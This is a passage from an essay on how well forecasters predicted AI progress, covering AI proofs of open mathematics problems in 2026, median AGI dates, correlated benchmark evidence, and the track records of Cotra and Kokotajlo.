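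In August 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining Millennium problems as out of AI's reach. The next month, AI solved one of them, which concerned the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. A mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had thought one of these results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction."

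A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed in November. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report, says that the Anthropic number theorist Levent Alpöge and Claude found it in about six weeks, and that a computer has checked its roughly 17 million lines. A month earlier, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had guessed that people and AI would solve the problem together around 2050.

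In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected anything like this. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy."

These outcomes are stronger evidence against some forecasts than others. A forecast of a 60% chance by 2040 is compatible with success in 2026. The researchers' median of 2054 did much worse, because it implied a wait of about 30 years and the actual wait was 21 months. A forecaster whose probability rose evenly to 50% over those 30 years would have given success within 21 months a chance of about 3%.

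The researchers' AGI dates are not necessarily decades too late as well. A year before the mathematics forecast, a similar group had put machines outperforming people at every task at 2047, earlier than the 2054 date for mathematics. They apparently thought a famous proof would be among the last things AI achieved. AI has now produced several without matching people at everything else, so they were wrong about the order as well as the speed. Mathematics needed less general ability than they had assumed, perhaps because a computer can check a proof.

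### Does short-term accuracy carry over to AGI dates?

So far there is little evidence that forecasters' accuracy is related to their long-term views. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about four times in ten. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

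One reason is that benchmark results are not independent. Someone could compare the tournament's experts and superforecasters by dividing the probabilities they gave to each of the four AI results and multiplying the ratios:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

Four independent results would favor the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1, but the same general improvement in AI probably raised all four scores. If they count as only one observation, the ratio falls to the fourth root of 65, or less than 3 to 1. The evidence from Todd's 18 months has the same weakness, because a single fast trend made most of the slow forecasts wrong.

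Forecasters who agree about benchmark scores can also disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example. Lifland thinks high scores are much stronger evidence of how close AGI is than Erdil does, so they could predict the same scores and still give AGI dates more than a decade apart. Almost everyone underestimated revenue, which is harder for skeptics to dismiss than benchmark scores because customers pay for work they find useful.

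A forecaster can get most trends right and still get the date wrong because of one parameter. Cotra's "biological anchors" model, an influential earlier forecast, was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The real figure was about 200%, according to a review by Scott Alexander that a reader quoted in response to Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading. Over five years, improving by 30% a year makes algorithms about four times as efficient, while improving by 200% a year makes them 243 times as efficient.

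Kokotajlo has the best long record of anyone who wrote *AI 2027*, though he tended to expect events later than they happened. In his 2021 forecast, he expected American chip controls in mid-2024 and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, both happened in late 2022. His record is a good reason to listen to him about the next few years, but it covers the period before AI could do much of its own research, and his AGI median depends on what happens after that.

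The tournament's next questions come due in 2030, and one of them is more directly about AGI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.
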